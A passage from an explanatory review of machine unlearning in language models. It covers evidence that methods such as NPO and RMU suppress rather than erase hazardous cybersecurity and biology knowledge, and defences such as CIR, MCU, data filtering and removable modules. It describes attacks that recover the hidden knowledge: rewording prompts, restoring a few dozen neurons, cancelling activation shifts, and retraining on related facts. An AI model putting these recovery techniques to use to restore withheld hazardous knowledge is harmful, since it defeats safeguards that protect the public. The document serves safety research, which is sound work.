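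Even so, some of the knowledge survived. After NPO, one model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about another author's parents, which it could not have done by guessing.

*Nullify* (2026) includes the comparison missing here, between the original model and a never-trained one. It uses about 11,200 adversarial prompts of six kinds and counts a leak only if the reply contains the exact answer. On average, the original model leaked in 39.1 percent of cases and the never-trained model in 9.5 percent. With this strict scoring, guessing accounts for about a quarter of the original model's leaks. The obvious next step for Gupta and colleagues would be to make the same comparison.

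An altered model may pass one test for deleted knowledge and fail another. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), the experimenters planted two secrets in language models, applied unlearning and ran a standard check, which indicated that both were gone. One was gone, and on one model the success rate of attempts to extract it fell from 92 percent to 2 percent. The other was intact, and a single prompt that the check didn't include still extracted it every time.

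### Inside models that unlearned hacking knowledge

Prompts can miss knowledge that a model still has, so the best recent evidence comes from looking inside the models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using publicly released models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. The detailed figures appear in 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the research, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

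Some of the 23 models did little better than chance on WMDP's usual multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Unlearning can evidently damage a model's ability to pick a letter while leaving most of its knowledge of the subject intact. Reisizadeh and colleagues had seen a similar effect on the biology questions. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, a model altered with NPO chose it more than 90 percent of the time.

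Shone and Dunlap describe two ways the knowledge stayed hidden in the models. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that scrambles the later computation. They compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a particular kind of input. The methods that looked best on the ordinary test, because they lowered scores the most, worked this way.

In other models, the right answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the layers near the output then suppress it. NPO and three other methods had this effect. They made a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text respond 3 to 50 times more strongly, and in one case hundreds of times. Patil and colleagues had found the same pattern in edited versions of GPT-J three years earlier.

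The strongest evidence that the knowledge survived is that small changes brought some of it back. In several of the altered models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier behaviour was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again (one of the models tested has about 460,000 neurons). In a companion study, deleting a single fact usually meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons, so a few dozen neurons are unlikely to have stored all those answers themselves. They more plausibly controlled access to knowledge held elsewhere in the weights.

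The other nine models failed to rank the right answer first on most of these questions, but they may still have had the knowledge. Models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, which are apparently among the nine, ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. Unlearning had shifted their hidden states in a common direction whenever they read about cybersecurity, and cancelling that shift raised the figure to 72 to 84 percent. This result is strong evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion, based on their probes, that CUT, their first method, did more than mask the information.

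The question is still open for the rest of the nine. Shone and Dunlap say only that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A model never trained on the forget set would presumably still answer some of the questions correctly from general knowledge of computing, so not every correct answer comes from the forget set.

### When suppression is enough

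Much of this evidence depends on access to the weights. For a company that keeps its weights private, the 38 percent that Patil and colleagues recovered from the hidden states is mostly irrelevant, but the 29 percent they recovered by rewording the prompt still matters.

How much harm the remaining leaks do depends on whether the attacker can recognise the right answer. Somebody looking for Feld's phone number can ring twenty candidates, so a list of twenty is almost as useful as the number itself. But somebody who gets twenty different versions of a difficult laboratory procedure may have no practical way to tell which one works. Suppression that occasionally leaks the right answer among many wrong ones should therefore protect better against weapons misuse than against a determined stalker.

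Some researchers leave the weights unchanged. *Nullify* adjusts the hidden states while the model runs, which reduced average leakage on the adversarial prompts to 9.5 percent, the same as for the never-trained model. But the two models differed widely on individual types of prompt. On one type, the protected model leaked 22 percent of the time and the never-trained model 9 percent, while on multiple-choice and fill-in questions the protected model leaked 3 percent of the time and the never-trained model 21 percent.

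*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a detector to decide when to intervene. Adversarial prompts recovered little of the WMDP cybersecurity knowledge. The detector needs careful tuning because a strict threshold lets some hazardous requests through, while a loose one disrupts harmless requests.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* defends this approach in principle. Most of the harm people worry about comes from a model's outputs, so the paper proposes that unlearning research aim for statistical guarantees about them. It would leave keeping attackers from reconstructing training text from the weights to a separate line of work. This division seems sensible for a company that runs its own model, and it avoids promising a kind of deletion that nobody can yet demonstrate.

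This protection ends if the weights leak or the company later releases them. Even without the weights, a customer who can fine-tune the model through the company's service may be able to weaken the protection. Li and colleagues count harmful fine-tuning through such a service among the threats that unlearning must withstand.

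## Whether the knowledge returns with further training

Under Standard 3, a model should relearn deleted knowledge no faster than a model never trained on it would learn it. This is awkward to test. When Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the altered Llama 2 on a tenth of the Harry Potter text, it regained much of its familiarity with the books, but it may have learned some of that anew from the fine-tuning text.

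### Recovering some facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing the model on others. They divided a set of facts into five parts, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four parts and asked it about the fifth. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If unlearning had removed all the facts from the weights, retraining on some of them could not restore others that nobody can guess from the first.
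2. Nobody can guess the facts in the fifth part from those in the other four.
3. After the retraining, the model answers questions about the fifth part nearly as well as the original model does.
4. The weights therefore still held those facts.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as "removed" when the altered weights do not depend on it at all. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 and the training text had said so, unlearning should still produce the same weights, apart from chance differences between training runs. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning and Y is the answer. I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help predict the other. This requirement is a little weaker than standard 4. A model that answers every question about Nora Feld with gibberish could meet it, because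 the gibberish would be the same whatever her number was.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 with eight billion weights and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years asks for the dates of twentieth-century events.
- MMLU is the broad exam, regrouped into categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped is a subset of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions without near-duplicates.
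- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

Each part contained 157 questions, so retraining on four parts used 628. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient difference (training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5 percent.

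All three methods failed on facts the model had learned in its original training. After retraining, the altered models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's accuracy. The original model had received the same retraining, so both it and the altered models benefited from practice with the question format.

Some of the 88 percent could reflect guessing, which alone gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 65 percent, a retrained model with 88 percent of that accuracy scores 57.2 percent. The original is then 40 points above chance and the retrained model 32.2 points above, so about 80 percent of the margin over chance has returned. A model that had lost all of this knowledge and guessed would still reach 25/65, or 38 percent, of the original's accuracy.

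Deeb and Roger also checked whether the need to preserve other knowledge had limited the unlearning. On the Years dataset, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, and retraining still restored most of the dates.

### Could the model have guessed?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger tested this directly on Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the fifth part was 31.2 percent. That is slightly above chance, but it is the highest result from many training settings, and sampling error alone could be about 5.5 points.

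The main result does not hold on the dataset with the best control. RMU hid the birthdays and retraining brought them back, but after the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 percent. Since no model can score above 100 percent, these models answered fewer than 35 percent of the questions correctly, about the same as a model never trained on the birthdays. Two of the three methods may therefore have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a finished model invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on a real model's knowledge.

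The other three datasets have no such control, since nobody has a comparable model that never read about twentieth-century history. For WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger filtered out all but 785 of 3,260 questions. But a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the fact. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) looked at 28 cybersecurity questions from this set. The right answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, and in 14 percent of the others. Retraining might partly teach a model to choose long answers.

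This trick is little use on Years, where the options are four nearby dates. A model might instead work out some dates from other things it knows. Juan Carlos became king of Spain two days after Franco died, so a model that remembers the year of Franco's death can answer the question about Juan Carlos. Still, tricks and deductions seem unlikely to account for most of the recovery on three such different datasets, especially as Shone and Dunlap found surviving knowledge by looking inside models.

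A model that passes the retraining test may still have the knowledge. Retraining recovers suppressed facts because undoing the suppression of some tends to undo it for the rest. Deeb and Roger point out that this might fail if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model. They tried one fairly hard case, in which they taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then changed only the second half so that it would stop giving some people's birthdays but keep giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

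### Unlearning designed to survive retraining

These results are evidence against the methods of 2024, but they don't rule out every possible method. Sondej and Yang think the older methods fail because they damage concepts that many facts share. For example, a model could become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it lost that fact, or because it lost the concept of a capital. In a small Llama model, the weight changes that weakened this sentence also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84 percent as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on other facts about capitals repairs the shared concept, which also restores the answer "Paris".

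Their method, CIR, tries to leave shared concepts alone. The change to a layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers, one that enters the layer and one that carries the error signal back from the output. CIR first finds the principal components of these lists, which are the directions in which they vary most across the forget set. It then subtracts everything that lies along the average or along the leading components p₁, p₂ and so on:

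a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ,

where a′ is the list after removal of its average direction. If a′ is (10, 1) and the only common direction is (1, 0), CIR keeps (0, 1). The developer uses only what is left to change the weights. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the incoming list and 36 from the error signal.

The researchers stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, the unlearning achieved before that point survived retraining, but most of the later unlearning was reversible. They report that, after retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best older method on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the older methods lowered accuracy by almost nothing.

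Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical account of the same weakness. They measured how far unlearning moves the hidden states along each principal component, and how much of that movement retraining reverses. Older methods mostly move the few dominant components, and retraining often reverses more than 90 percent of that. Under simplifying assumptions, the share reversed along component k after T training steps is about

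1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. If c·σₖ²·T is 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 percent. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

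The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Each cell gives accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining, in percent.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

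After retraining, the RMU models had 64 to 91 percent of the original model's margin over chance, the CIR models had 12 to 37 percent, and the models altered with both CIR and MCU had 4 to 20 percent. The newer methods also lowered MMLU scores far less. The original model scored 65.1, the models altered with CIR, with or without MCU, scored above 63, and the RMU models scored between 45 and 57.

The evidence for this explanation is reasonably good. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on cybersecurity returned to 37.6 percent, no better than with CIR alone. However, combining CIR with an older technique that looks for weights whose close neighbours perform similarly held cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5 percent, a better result than MCU's, though MCU did better on the other two datasets.

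Both papers retrained models for many passes on very little material. For the WMDP topics, Xiao and colleagues used 100 passes over roughly 115 biology or 160 cybersecurity questions and tested on a few dozen others. They also simulated an attacker who has the original model and trains the altered one to imitate the original's internal computations. This recovered little (28.7 percent on cybersecurity and 28.0 percent on biology), but it was not clearly a stronger test than ordinary retraining, which recovered more on cybersecurity.

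The low scores could mean that the knowledge is gone, but they could also mean that each fact now has to be restored separately. CIR and MCU both target what is specific to each fact, and Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss knowledge hidden fact by fact. Examining the internals of these models, as Shone and Dunlap did with others, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The CIR model also scored 20.2 percent on cybersecurity, which is worse than guessing and a bad sign for standard 4.

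### Leaving the knowledge out of the training text

A developer can also remove the hazardous text before training, so that the model trains only on what the filter missed of it. Researchers still need to test how long an attacker would have to train such a model on the removed text before it learned the hazardous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological vocabulary. The stricter version dropped these documents, which made up between 8 and 10 percent of the total. In the last phase of training, the other version passed them to a small classifier, which allowed some back in. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models scored at about chance on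 WMDP biology questions without lettered options, and they lost no measurable general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, this one trains on the knowledge that the developer wanted to keep out, which any model will eventually learn. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

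O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Someone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good hazardous text to be harder to obtain than compute, but they did not test how much of it an attacker would need.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge to a filtered model as to one altered with RMU. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th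 of the computing power.

Filtering training data cannot remove knowledge from a model that already exists. If Feld complains after training, the developer has to retrain it from scratch. Filtering also produces only one set of knowledge per training run, so a company that wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else must train two models.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable module

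GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is an attempt to avoid that cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training then always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, half the time in their main experiment. On ordinary text, training always updates the general weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it. The output of a layer is

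h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the general part, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 or 0. Setting the virology module's m to 0, or deleting the module, takes its contribution away. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run.

Roland and colleagues score models by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. Their smallest test used children's stories sorted by topic and a model of 26 million weights. These are the average ratios on the topics that the model was supposed to lack:

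| Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The ratios are high even for filtering, because a model learns most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens by training on other stories.

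The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again matched filtering, while retraining reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the gap between the knowledge kept and the knowledge removed, measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

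GRAM did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels. Filtering let the unlabelled virology papers through as ordinary text, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, apparently because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs much of what the unlabelled papers teach.

The attacker in these experiments retrained on only about half a million tokens per subject, a 600th of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and MaxEnt was the only unlearning method in the comparison. The results are therefore weak evidence of how GRAM compares with CIR or MCU. GRAM also did no better in the main test than a simpler alternative, in which the developer trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small detachable set of weights for each subject, although these sets worked less well when combined. Nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts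 with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary and says that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that the company isn't sure any ever will.

### Knowledge that overlaps, and knowledge that comes from elsewhere

Both approaches depend on separating hazardous knowledge from the rest. Much of what helps someone make a vaccine would also help them make a weapon, and Anthropic accepts that some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered their models' scores in biology, a subject they had wanted the models to retain. GRAM reduces the problem because a developer can switch the module on for vetted users, but everyone else loses the beneficial uses along with the harmful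 ones.

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts and gave the models the abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, since they could still read and reason about biology. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the hidden states on hazardous topics prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A model that can search the web may find such text by itself.

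Rathi and Radford worry that a large enough model could pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful in the prompt. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. A model that reasons well might also work out dangerous information it never read. The trend towards more effective filtering was measured in models of at most five billion weights, so it can't rule out these possibilities for the far more capable models of 2026.

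A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this objection in a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work. One reply was that an attacker who has to feed a model a large amount of virology and have it work out the rest needs more computing power than one whose model already knows the subject. A company that runs its own model can also watch for such prompts. With an open release, the extra computing power is the only remaining obstacle, and it shrinks as models get better at reasoning from less information.
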